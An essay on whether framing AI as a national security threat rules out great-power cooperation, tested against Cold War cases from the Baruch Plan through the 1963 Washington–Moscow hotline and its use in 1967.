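# Security framing and superpower cooperation: Cold War precedents and what they imply for AI

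## The claim that security framing rules out cooperation

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Governments have treated nuclear weapons this way since 1945, and some American writers and companies now want the same treatment for advanced artificial intelligence. Critics argue that a government that sees a technology as a matter of national survival cannot cooperate on it with its main rival. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union are probably the best test of this claim. For most of four decades, each regarded the other as a mortal threat. During that time they failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, but they agreed on an emergency communications link, a partial ban on nuclear tests, and rules for warships that met at sea. The question has some practical interest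 because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents.

### The dispute over AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had started an investment firm, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the coming decade of AI. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within that decade, and wrote that it "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He argued that the government should bring development into a single secured program, which he called the Project. He thought a lead over China would keep a dictatorship from gaining a decisive military advantage. It would also leave time for safety, because a country that was one or two years ahead, rather than one or two months, could spend an extra six months making its systems safe.

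Aschenbrenner thought a treaty was fanciful. He argued that if two governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, each would also see that a few months' delay might put it permanently behind the other. Each would expect the other to break out of an agreement, so each would have reason to break out first.

Gideon Futerman, who writes on existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse without recovery), replied in July 2024 with *Against Aschenbrenner*. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity", and noted that it usually presented China as the enemy and seldom the technology. He thought the essay could help bring about the race it described. Once leaders believe that the nation survives only if it stays ahead, they will not consider a moratorium or trust a rival enough to join it in a single international project.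 They may even race when they have no close competitor. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb effort had failed, and Americans in the late 1950s worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist. A lead would not make a government much more cautious either, because a government that had built its whole AI project on the idea of supremacy would first have to give up that idea.

Futerman also saw a danger of war. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner supposed, a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would have a motive to strike early. (The same fear might persuade both sides to leave the thing unbuilt, which Futerman took as grounds for more hope about an agreement.)

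*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies the complaint to domestic policy. It argues that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security turn choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of survival, and that the big AI companies have adopted the same language in their submissions to the federal government. But not everyone who starts from national security endorses the Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends national security as the most effective framework for AI, and its lessons from the nuclear age include keeping AI chips away from rogue actors, an aim two rival great powers could share.

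Aschenbrenner and Futerman both expect that governments which see superintelligence as the key to national survival would find a treaty very hard to keep. Aschenbrenner thinks any government that understands the technology will be forced to this view, while Futerman thinks people like Aschenbrenner talk governments into it.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Futerman's vocabulary comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. In his 1995 essay "Securitization and Desecuritization", Wæver argued that calling something a security issue is itself an act. An official who declares something a matter of national security claims a right to use special means, much as a person who makes a promise creates an obligation. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this core idea into a framework in *Security: A New Framework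 for Analysis* (1998).

A securitizing actor, normally someone with authority, declares that a threat endangers the existence of something valued, called the referent object, which is most often a state. The actor asks for extraordinary measures such as secrecy, emergency spending, detention or force. The attempt fails unless an audience accepts the claim or at least lets it pass. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a successful attempt takes the issue out of the normal rules and procedures of politics and the public argument that usually goes with them.

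President Harry Truman's speech of March 1947 has all the parts. Truman (the actor) told Congress (the audience) that communist pressure on Greece and Turkey (the threat) endangered free peoples and the security of the United States (the referent objects). He asked for $400 million in aid, an unusual commitment in peacetime, and Congress agreed.

The number of people a danger kills does not determine whether states treat it as a security threat. Futerman gives a hypothetical example of a power plant just across a border whose air pollution kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant, but if a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a real option. States also differ in what they want to protect. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European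 Union and China and finds an impulse to securitize AI in all three, but in China the state treats the threats as challenges to social stability and national development.

Wæver himself preferred less security and more politics. He used the term "desecuritization" for moving an issue out of emergency mode and into ordinary politics. In later work (2000) he listed several ways to do this. One that bears directly on the Cold War is for governments to keep an issue on the security agenda but choose responses that do not set off a security dilemma, the spiral in which each side's defensive steps alarm the other. So even the theory's founder allowed that people who still thought in terms of threats could show restraint.

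### Threats larger than the nation

The early theory dealt mostly with states because, as Buzan and Wæver (2009) restate in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, states easily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who warns on behalf of all humanity has trouble finding an audience. Buzan and Wæver then added a level called macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is something larger than a state, such as a civilization, a political creed or the human species. They proposed four examples: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change, and the war on terror.

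Buzan and Wæver count the Cold War as a macrosecuritization, even though it was a contest between two states, because each side claimed to defend a way of life that would be best for everyone, and this claim subsumed local conflicts from Indonesia to the Arctic. From the late 1940s, two macrosecuritizations ran side by side, one against the rival camp and one against nuclear weapons. A large referent object does not by itself lead to cooperation, since a defender of "the free world" may behave exactly like a defender of the United States. Futerman makes a similar point about Aschenbrenner.

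Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar, applied the theory to the historical record in his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), though it is usually dated 2023. Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35, before he could turn it into a book.

He asked why states so often fail to act against threats to human survival. He studied three cases closely: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014 onward. He also covered, more briefly, the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter (the prediction that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet), global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, the climate emergency, and biodiversity loss.

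Sears found that two accounts of the danger competed in these episodes, one treating humanity as what must be protected and the other the nation. When the great powers accept the first, they can reach a consensus. When the second, national securitization, wins, they put their own power first and fear "the Other" more than the common threat. The dissertation's abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, gives three conditions that determine which account wins: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence the advocates of each account have at home, and what the leaders themselves believe about the threat.

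Sears calls it macrosecuritization failure when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue warns of a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states respond too weakly "to reduce or neutralize the danger and ensure the security of humankind". He judged the responses to the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons to be successes to some degree.

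These successes vary widely in how much they prove. The ozone hole was an easy case because no great power thought its military strength depended on refrigerants. Biological weapons were a harder case, but cooperation on them was less successful. The 1972 convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it by running a large secret weapons program.

### Two objections

Futerman's essay, which relied heavily on Sears, called national securitization "definitionally" dangerous because it leads to macrosecuritization failure, which by definition includes a threat that states have not dealt with. One reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman agreed that he had put it badly and said the claim to contest was the causal one, that macrosecuritization fails because the national account wins. He added that the definition was slippery, and that he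 could imagine warnings on behalf of humanity failing while effective action followed anyway.

This last concession deserves more attention than it got. Suppose two governments ignore every appeal to humanity but install safeguards against accidental war because their own generals want them, and the danger falls. Whether this counts as a failure in Sears's sense depends on whether one emphasizes "reduce" or "ensure". Sears chose his cases by threat, so modest safeguards of this kind hardly appear in his list. There is also a risk of circularity, because a historian who knows that negotiations collapsed will easily conclude that the national account must have prevailed. A historian can avoid this by using what officials said and wrote beforehand to establish what they thought they were protecting, without considering how the negotiations ended.

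The other objection was that Futerman had left out incentives. A reader said he wrote as if governments chose between two narratives, when they are driven by the danger of falling behind and the ease of cheating. Futerman admitted that he had overlooked Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties, but he thought its pessimism depended on one theory of how states behave. Under another theory, defensive realism, states mostly want to keep what they have and may prefer a stable balance to a race. Confident predictions of a race can also help start one. Even if a treaty proved unstable, national securitization would not necessarily be the best course, because governments could still handle AI through ordinary regulation, technical standards and risk management.

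The reader was only partly satisfied. He answered that someone who warns against securitization has to show that it is more dangerous on balance than pursuing an agreement that may fall apart, which carries its own risks. Futerman pointed back to Sears's cases, but they are limited evidence for that comparison. There are only ten, several are unfinished, and few would have required a great power to give up a military advantage. The objection is weaker against Sears's own argument, because his first condition, the distribution of power, already concerns incentives.

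Other scholars give hostile framing a smaller part in the failure to control atomic energy. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but emphasizes timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people did see the threat, the military and political arrangements built around the weapon had made it hard to remove. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for general readers, adds that nuclear deterrence seems to make major wars rarer but to lead eventually to a far worse one, so each generation enjoys the benefit and passes most of the risk to the next. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look at the same talks of the 1940s and at climate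 diplomacy from 1987 to 1992. They conclude that policymakers in a world of sovereign states are inclined to "eternalize" global threats, an explanation based on how officials place a danger in time. If either account is right, better rhetoric in 1946 would not have been enough to bring atomic energy under control.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that security framing rules out cooperation may mean quite different things by it:

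1. Impossibility: national securitization makes cooperation with the rival impossible.
2. Confinement: national securitization confines cooperation to narrow risk reduction, meaning measures that make accidental, unauthorized or mistaken use of force less likely without requiring either side to disarm.
3. Insufficiency: national securitization prevents a response sufficient to remove the danger.

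Sears defends the insufficiency claim. Futerman moves between insufficiency, impossibility and confinement. He writes that states in an AI race would lack the trust to collaborate, which is close to the impossibility claim. But his main examples of what would be lost are a moratorium and a joint project, and someone who accepts the confinement claim would expect to lose those too.

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that security framing makes cooperation impossible, but it must meet two conditions. First, both governments must still have regarded each other as threats to survival when they agreed. If relations had already thawed, a defender of the claim could attribute the agreement to desecuritization. Second, the measure must have had the support, or at least the acceptance, of the state's security establishment, meaning its military, intelligence and nuclear weapons bodies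 and the officials and legislators who direct them. A measure that a president imposed on unwilling generals would show only that politicians can sometimes overrule the security view.

The confinement claim would be refuted if rivals had agreed, for reasons of national security, to limit or give up weapons or activities that their armed forces valued. The more they sacrificed, the stronger the evidence would be, so a ban on something neither side still wanted would prove little. If rivals had adopted hotlines and codes of conduct but every proposal for real limits had failed, that would support the claim.

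Insufficiency is the hardest to test. No US–Soviet measure can refute it, because thousands of nuclear weapons still exist. But their survival does not establish it either, since nobody can observe how the two governments would have acted had they put humanity first. The best evidence against it would be a great danger that states removed while thinking in national terms. Failures with another cause would also weaken it, and global warming may be one. For decades governments dealt with the climate mostly through ordinary diplomacy and regulation, with little talk of national survival, and emissions kept rising.

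### The shared interest of enemies

Some American strategists of the Cold War would have rejected impossibility outright, and their reasons did not require anyone to put humanity before the nation. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin began from the thought that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither of them wants. They counted as arms control any military cooperation between potential enemies that made war less likely, limited the destruction if it came, or cut the cost of preparing for it. (Later usage is often narrower. It keeps "arms control" for agreed limits on the possession, testing, deployment or use of weapons, and has other names, such as risk reduction, for the rest.)

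Suppose that each side has bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could destroy on the ground. In a crisis, each has a reason to fire first, if only because it suspects the other of thinking the same. A false alarm or a disobedient officer could then start a war that both governments badly wanted to avoid. Each side is therefore safer when its enemy is well informed, has firm control over its own weapons and is confident that they would survive an attack. A general who cares only about his own country can want all of that for the other side. Cooperation of this kind does not always require a treaty. Schelling and Halperin also had in mind tacit understandings and steps that one government takes alone in the hope that the other will follow.

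Sears presented the security of the nation and the security of humanity as rivals for a government's attention, but they hardly compete when the threat is accidental war. Lewis-Jones (2025) concedes part of this in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, an article in Sears's own line of work. He writes that the two kinds of security are distinct but often intertwined, because a state that neglects the survival of humanity undermines its own.

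The shared interest is limited to avoiding a war that nobody wants. It gives neither side a reason to give up a weapon it hopes to win with or bargain with, and it leads to cooperation only if both governments believe in the common danger. Some kinds of cooperation also help the enemy while reassuring him. For example, inspectors who count missiles also learn where the missiles are.

### The rivalry in outline

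The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany as allies and fell out soon after 1945, first over the future of Germany and Eastern Europe. They led opposing alliances, NATO from 1949 and the Warsaw Pact from 1955. They armed opposite sides in wars from Korea to Afghanistan but avoided open war with each other.

For four years, only the United States had atomic bombs. The first proposals for international control, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, date from this period. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by the mid-1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Missiles cut the warning time for an attack from hours to about half an hour. The United States stayed well ahead in numbers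 through the early 1960s, but the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range forces by around 1970. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s, and the Soviet stockpile peaked at around 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

The two states also differed in how much they could hide. American newspapers and congressional hearings revealed a lot about American forces. The Soviet Union was a closed country and, as the weaker side, used secrecy as a kind of defense. American negotiators therefore kept asking for inspections, which their Soviet counterparts tended to regard as spying.

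Tension rose and fell, and was probably at its worst in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The hotline and the test ban followed within a year. The agreement on incidents at sea came in 1972, under President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, at the height of the calmer period called détente. Relations soured again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and improved under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

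## Failed attempts at nuclear control and transparency, 1946–1958

Most support for the claim that security framing rules out cooperation comes from the first dozen years of the nuclear age. Between 1946 and 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed international ownership of atomic energy, flights over each other's territory, and safeguards against surprise attack, but agreed on none of them. The first of these ideas, international ownership, was by far the most ambitious.

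### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The United Nations was about to set up a commission on the subject, and the United States needed a proposal. Acheson's committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and three company executives. The group finished in under two months.

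In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting uranium or thorium, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. The Authority would therefore control the world's uranium and thorium deposits and operate the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. States could keep research reactors, radioactive tracers and some power reactors under license. The consultants rejected a system in which states promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked on them. A plant that makes plutonium for power can also make it for weapons, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of people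 doing lawful work. Under the Authority, a uranium mine in national hands would itself be a violation, so inspectors would only have to find it.

The Authority would have had at most a token guard. Its protection was to come from spreading its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and could take over the ones on theirs, so the plan did not depend on every government behaving well. It also relied partly on the hope that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, making it very hard to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that other scientists attacked this idea soon after publication and that it has not held up.

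The consultants said much less about the order of steps. They insisted that the Authority control raw materials first. The United States could go on making bombs for a time, and negotiators would settle when its stockpile, plants and laboratory should close or pass to the Authority. The consultants thought this timetable would affect whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether it would work. They also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", a conclusion Soviet readers could also draw.

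### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and altered their plan. He reduced the Authority's ownership of mines and refineries, in favor of private industry, and added penalties for violations. In his speech of June 14, 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offenses that ranged from owning a bomb to obstructing the Authority's work. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

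Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order of steps as a hidden American veto. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States gave up little and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint in 1946. He said that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Baruch made the bargain harsher, but it was already lopsided in the earlier plan by Barnard and colleagues, which Oppenheimer helped to write and which also put raw materials first.

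Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a draft treaty that reversed the order of Baruch's plan. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy their stocks within three months of its entry into force. Each government would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. As the only country with atomic bombs, the United States alone would have had to give something up. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoning wells and on firing certain explosive projectiles, according to the press report *SOVIET'S PROPOSAL* in Papers Past.

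Each side had fair reasons to suspect a trap. The United States would not surrender its deterrent without adequate controls because American troops were going home while the Soviet army remained in Europe, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history page. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly in October that Baruch's plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues draw a similar lesson for AI, concluding that no rival will think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

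The two delegations also spent months debating the veto, which probably mattered little. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others could have gone to war over it regardless of the Security Council's rules. Wallace and Acheson pointed this out, but Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential and could hardly back down.

The Soviet position moved a little, according to cables from Stalin's personal files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov proposed, and Stalin approved, a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Stalin probably meant little by this. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash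 program to build the bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

At the end of December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the vote could have no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council. The dispute changed little after that. In January 1952 the Soviet Union offered to let a ban and "strict international control" take effect at the same moment, which met one old American objection. But it still wanted to limit what the control body could interfere in, according to a US government chronology in the document archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group.

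### Hostile framing or a bad bargain

Nathan Sears counted this episode as a failure in which concern for the nation defeated concern for humanity, and much of the American record fits that view. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb and open talks on international control. Bohr thought he had made an impression, but Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. News of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946 strengthened those who wanted secrecy. The armed forces opposed international control, and conservatives in Congress tended to side with them. By the middle of 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe find, the administration had given up whatever hope of agreement it had and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda.

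Arguments made at the time are hard to divide into appeals to humanity and appeals to national security. Baruch addressed his audience as "My Fellow Citizens of the World" and said they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. In the same speech, he said that no country would give up "winning weapons" unless it had more than words to reassure it. The consultants argued from American interests. They expected the position of the United States to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and they thought a country reluctant to strike first would be at a disadvantage once others had the bomb. Lewis-Jones thinks any successful appeal has to work this way, because states will protect humanity from nuclear war only if they come to see doing so as part of their own national security.

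Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. The hardest to resolve was a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors who saw enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb program would also have seen a great deal that could help an American attack, so there may have been no level of access that both governments could accept. The timetable raised a similar problem, since any sequence of steps left one side exposed for a while, and the two sides disagreed about how much each step was worth.

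Neither government wanted an agreement very badly. American officials valued the bomb as a substitute for a large army and as a source of diplomatic leverage, and most expected to stay ahead in any arms race. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. (The American stockpile was so secret that one war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.) Stalin seems to have feared neither the bomb nor an arms race.

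The bad bargain seems to be the better explanation, mainly because of Stalin. Appeals to humanity never had a hold on the Soviet side, so national appeals had nothing to displace. Still, the two explanations overlap, since a map of uranium deposits is dangerous only in an enemy's hands, and mutual hostility made every concession harder to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe list unlikely conditions that might have saved international control, including Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength, and leaders who were far more worried about an arms race. The last is close to what Sears had in mind.

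### Why the bomb stayed

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, January 2026) explains why a plan that failed in 1946 did not succeed once everyone had seen hydrogen bombs, though in principle it could have. The article treats the bomb as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people agree on its dangers only after they have come to depend on it.

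On this account, the bargain of deterrence then locked it in: fewer major wars now in exchange for a far worse one later. If deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the risk is about 4 percent over a president's four-year term and about 63 percent over a century. Each successive leader may therefore find the gamble acceptable. Voters do not press leaders very hard to change course. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seems distant and they see nothing they can do about it.

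The article applies the same reasoning to climate engineering and, more tentatively, to AI. Many people think humanity will face the danger of superintelligent AI once and then be either safe or lost. The article's author has since questioned this, because aligning AI may be a long and messy process and a solution may not last. If so, the risk in any one period could look small enough to accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a similar situation, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, and the top rung kills everyone, but nobody knows which rung is the top.

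Uchaev and Kvartalnov see a more fundamental obstacle. The system of sovereign states, they argue, assumes that history will go on indefinitely. A warning that a weapon may end humanity contradicts that assumption and so becomes an attack on the state system itself. Officials who work within that system therefore tend to reinterpret the weapon as something humanity can live with forever. This fits 1946 quite well, since the consultants' plan would have taken a whole industry out of national hands. It is less useful for explaining why particular proposals failed, and it gives no reason to expect trouble for measures that leave sovereignty alone. The lock-in article's explanation is easier to check against the record because it ties the outcome to what leaders believed and when.

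### Open Skies, 1955

By 1955 American planners worried less about who owned uranium than about a surprise nuclear attack. In May, as part of a larger disarmament plan, the Soviet Union proposed stationing inspectors at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they could notice an army preparing to move. At the Geneva summit in July, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed instead that the two countries exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. His proposal soon became known as Open Skies.

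Open Skies would not have required either side to give up any weapons, and it came from advisers who thought entirely in terms of national security. Khrushchev told Eisenhower on the day he proposed it that it was an espionage scheme. His objection had some basis, because American forces were already far less secret than Soviet ones and the United States stood to gain much more from the exchange. Photographs would also have shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than Americans feared, and Khrushchev wanted that fear to continue.

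The failure of Open Skies is weaker evidence than it seems that security framing blocks cooperation. Eisenhower later said that he had expected a refusal, so the offer was at least partly propaganda. He also had an alternative in the U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union without permission in July 1956. Satellites took over much of the work from 1960. Both governments eventually used national technical means, the sensors a state can use without entering the other's territory, to get a good part of what Open Skies had offered.

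### The Surprise Attack Conference, 1958

In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained that American bombers were flying toward its borders whenever American radar gave a false alarm. The United States responded by proposing an Arctic inspection zone, which the Soviet Union vetoed in the Security Council. Eisenhower and Khrushchev then agreed to send experts to Geneva to study how to prevent surprise attack. Five delegations from each alliance met there from November 10 to December 18.

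The Western experts wanted a technical discussion of which weapons could deliver a surprise attack, chiefly missiles and bombers, and how observers might monitor them. The Soviet delegation thought the danger came from the military confrontation in Europe, and above all from Germany. It proposed ground posts and aerial photography on both sides of the line dividing Europe, along with a one-third cut in foreign troops and a ban on nuclear weapons in both German states. The Western delegates had no authority to negotiate disarmament, the Soviet delegates saw little use in observation without it, and the conference could not agree on an agenda.

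Both sides sincerely feared a surprise attack, but they had different dangers in mind. Americans feared a sudden strike on their bomber bases. The Soviet Union had lost millions of people after the German invasion of June 1941, and it feared West Germany, which was now rearming inside NATO. Because both sides used the term "surprise attack", the difference did not become clear until their experts met.

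### What the failed proposals had in common

The Western proposals all required outsiders to look deep inside the Soviet Union, and disputes over inspection would also trouble the test-ban talks for years. Nearly every proposal also threatened to shift the balance of power. Baruch's timetable would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States had to give up its bombs, Gromyko's would have removed the American bombs at once, and the Soviet proposals of 1958 would have reduced American forces in Europe. Because intrusive inspection and a threatened shift in power usually came together, the cases cannot show exactly how much each contributed to the failures. Open Skies comes closest to isolating the effect of inspection, and it suggests that inspection alone could cause a proposal to fail, since the information itself affected relative power.

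None of the talks started from a narrow hazard that both governments recognized and described in the same way. The complaint about bombers and false alarms in April 1958 came closest, because an accidental war would have been a disaster for both countries. But the United States responded by proposing another inspection zone, which included Soviet territory.

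## The Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963

In 1958, the year of the Surprise Attack Conference, Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, each proposed a much smaller measure against accidental war, a direct line between the American president and the Soviet premier. The two governments built one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, which could have ended in nuclear war.

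### An idea that waited five years

In 1960 Gorkin published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev that ended with the question "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" He raised the idea of a hotline that year with Khrushchev and with Kennedy, who was running for president. Both men were interested, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017).

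American officers and diplomats, however, reportedly objected to a line that would let the president talk to the Russians without their knowledge, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed technical history. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, was an exception. He advised Kennedy to propose a telephone link at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but nobody raised it there.

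In 1962 both governments included better communication between their leaders in their draft treaties on general and complete disarmament. But the Soviet Union would not separate this measure from the rest of its program, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, an official American account. An inexpensive measure that both leaders liked therefore had to wait for a broad disarmament agreement that had almost no chance of being reached.

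### The Cuban missile crisis as a communication failure

Khrushchev first offered to settle the missile crisis in a letter of about 3,000 words, sent on October 26, 1962. American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode it. Before the White House had finished a reply, a second and harsher message arrived, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which of the two reflected Moscow's real position. Kennedy answered only the first. On October 27 Khrushchev broadcast a reply over Radio Moscow because he did not want to wait for diplomatic channels.

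Slow cables were only part of the problem. Simon and Simon (2020) point out in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* that Khrushchev had used the existing channels to assure Kennedy that he would not put missiles in Cuba. Kennedy therefore had reason to doubt anything else that came through them. A faster line would have spared both men some guesswork in October, but Khrushchev's assurances would still have been false.

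On December 12 the United States submitted a working paper, "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication", to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva. The paper described how one side might mistake an accident or an unauthorized act for a deliberate attack, and warned that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". It proposed several remedies that governments could adopt together or one at a time, including a communications link for emergencies.

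The working paper avoided two obstacles that had blocked earlier talks. Experts in 1958 had argued over who threatened whom, which a proposal about accidents did not have to settle. The Soviet Union could also now accept the link without accepting anything else. It did so on April 5, 1963, which surprised officials in Washington. They attributed the decision to the effect of the Cuban crisis, according to Steven Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines*, a survey of such links since 1963.

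On June 20, American and Soviet delegates in Geneva signed a memorandum of understanding to set up the link. The White House (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward" that day.

### How the line worked

The hotline carried text and was never a telephone. Both governments preferred text because it gave leaders time to think and to get a proper translation, whereas on the telephone they would have to respond at once. Voice encryption was also poor in 1963. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated each message so that it could judge the nuances for itself. Each country therefore supplied four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet to the other.

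The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, carried the operators' own messages and served as a backup. The backup was needed when a Danish bulldozer driver cut the cable near Copenhagen and when a Finnish farmer plowed it up.

The American terminal was in the Pentagon, under the control of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Six two-man teams worked there in eight-hour shifts, led by an officer who served as presidential translator. When a real message arrived, they locked the doors and reported directly to the president. Civilians ran the Soviet terminal, which may have been in Communist Party headquarters rather than the Kremlin. Washington sent a test message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour. The operators picked nonpolitical poems, short stories and passages on nature or music. For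 the opening test on August 30, 1963, the Americans sent the typing-practice sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, and the Soviets replied with a description of the sun setting over Moscow.

Encryption was a harder problem, because leaders would not discuss a crisis over a line others could read, and neither government could let the other examine its cipher machines. The two governments settled on the ETCRRM II, a machine that a Norwegian subsidiary of the American company ITT sold to anyone for about $1,000.

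The machine combined each message with a punched tape of random characters. A teleprinter represents a letter as five binary digits. The machine compared each digit with the matching digit on the tape and sent 0 if they were the same and 1 if they differed. If the letter was 10110 and the tape had 01101, it sent 11011. The machine at the other end, which held a copy of the tape, compared 11011 with 01101 and recovered 10110. An eavesdropper without the tape could learn only the message's length, since any group of digits could stand for any letter. This holds only if the tape is truly random and never reused, so the operators destroyed each tape after use.

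The secrecy depended entirely on the tapes, so either side's engineers could take the machine apart without learning how the other's embassies enciphered their cables. The Soviets insisted on producing their own keys, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, so each government made the tapes for the messages it sent. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, supplied the American tapes. Couriers carried copies to the sender's embassy in the other capital, which delivered them to the terminal there.

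### The Six-Day War, 1967

The United States reportedly used the line on the day of Kennedy's assassination. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first substantive message at 7:59 a.m. Washington time on June 5, 1967. Israel had gone to war that morning with Egypt, a Soviet ally. Kosygin's side asked more than once whether President Lyndon Johnson was at the machine, but he was not. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was surprised to learn that the line ended at the Pentagon, and he had it patched through to the White House.

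Kosygin and Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, and Kosygin began all but one of the exchanges. The link was quick. On the evening of June 6, one of Johnson's messages took five minutes to reach Moscow, although 38 minutes had already passed since he approved it.

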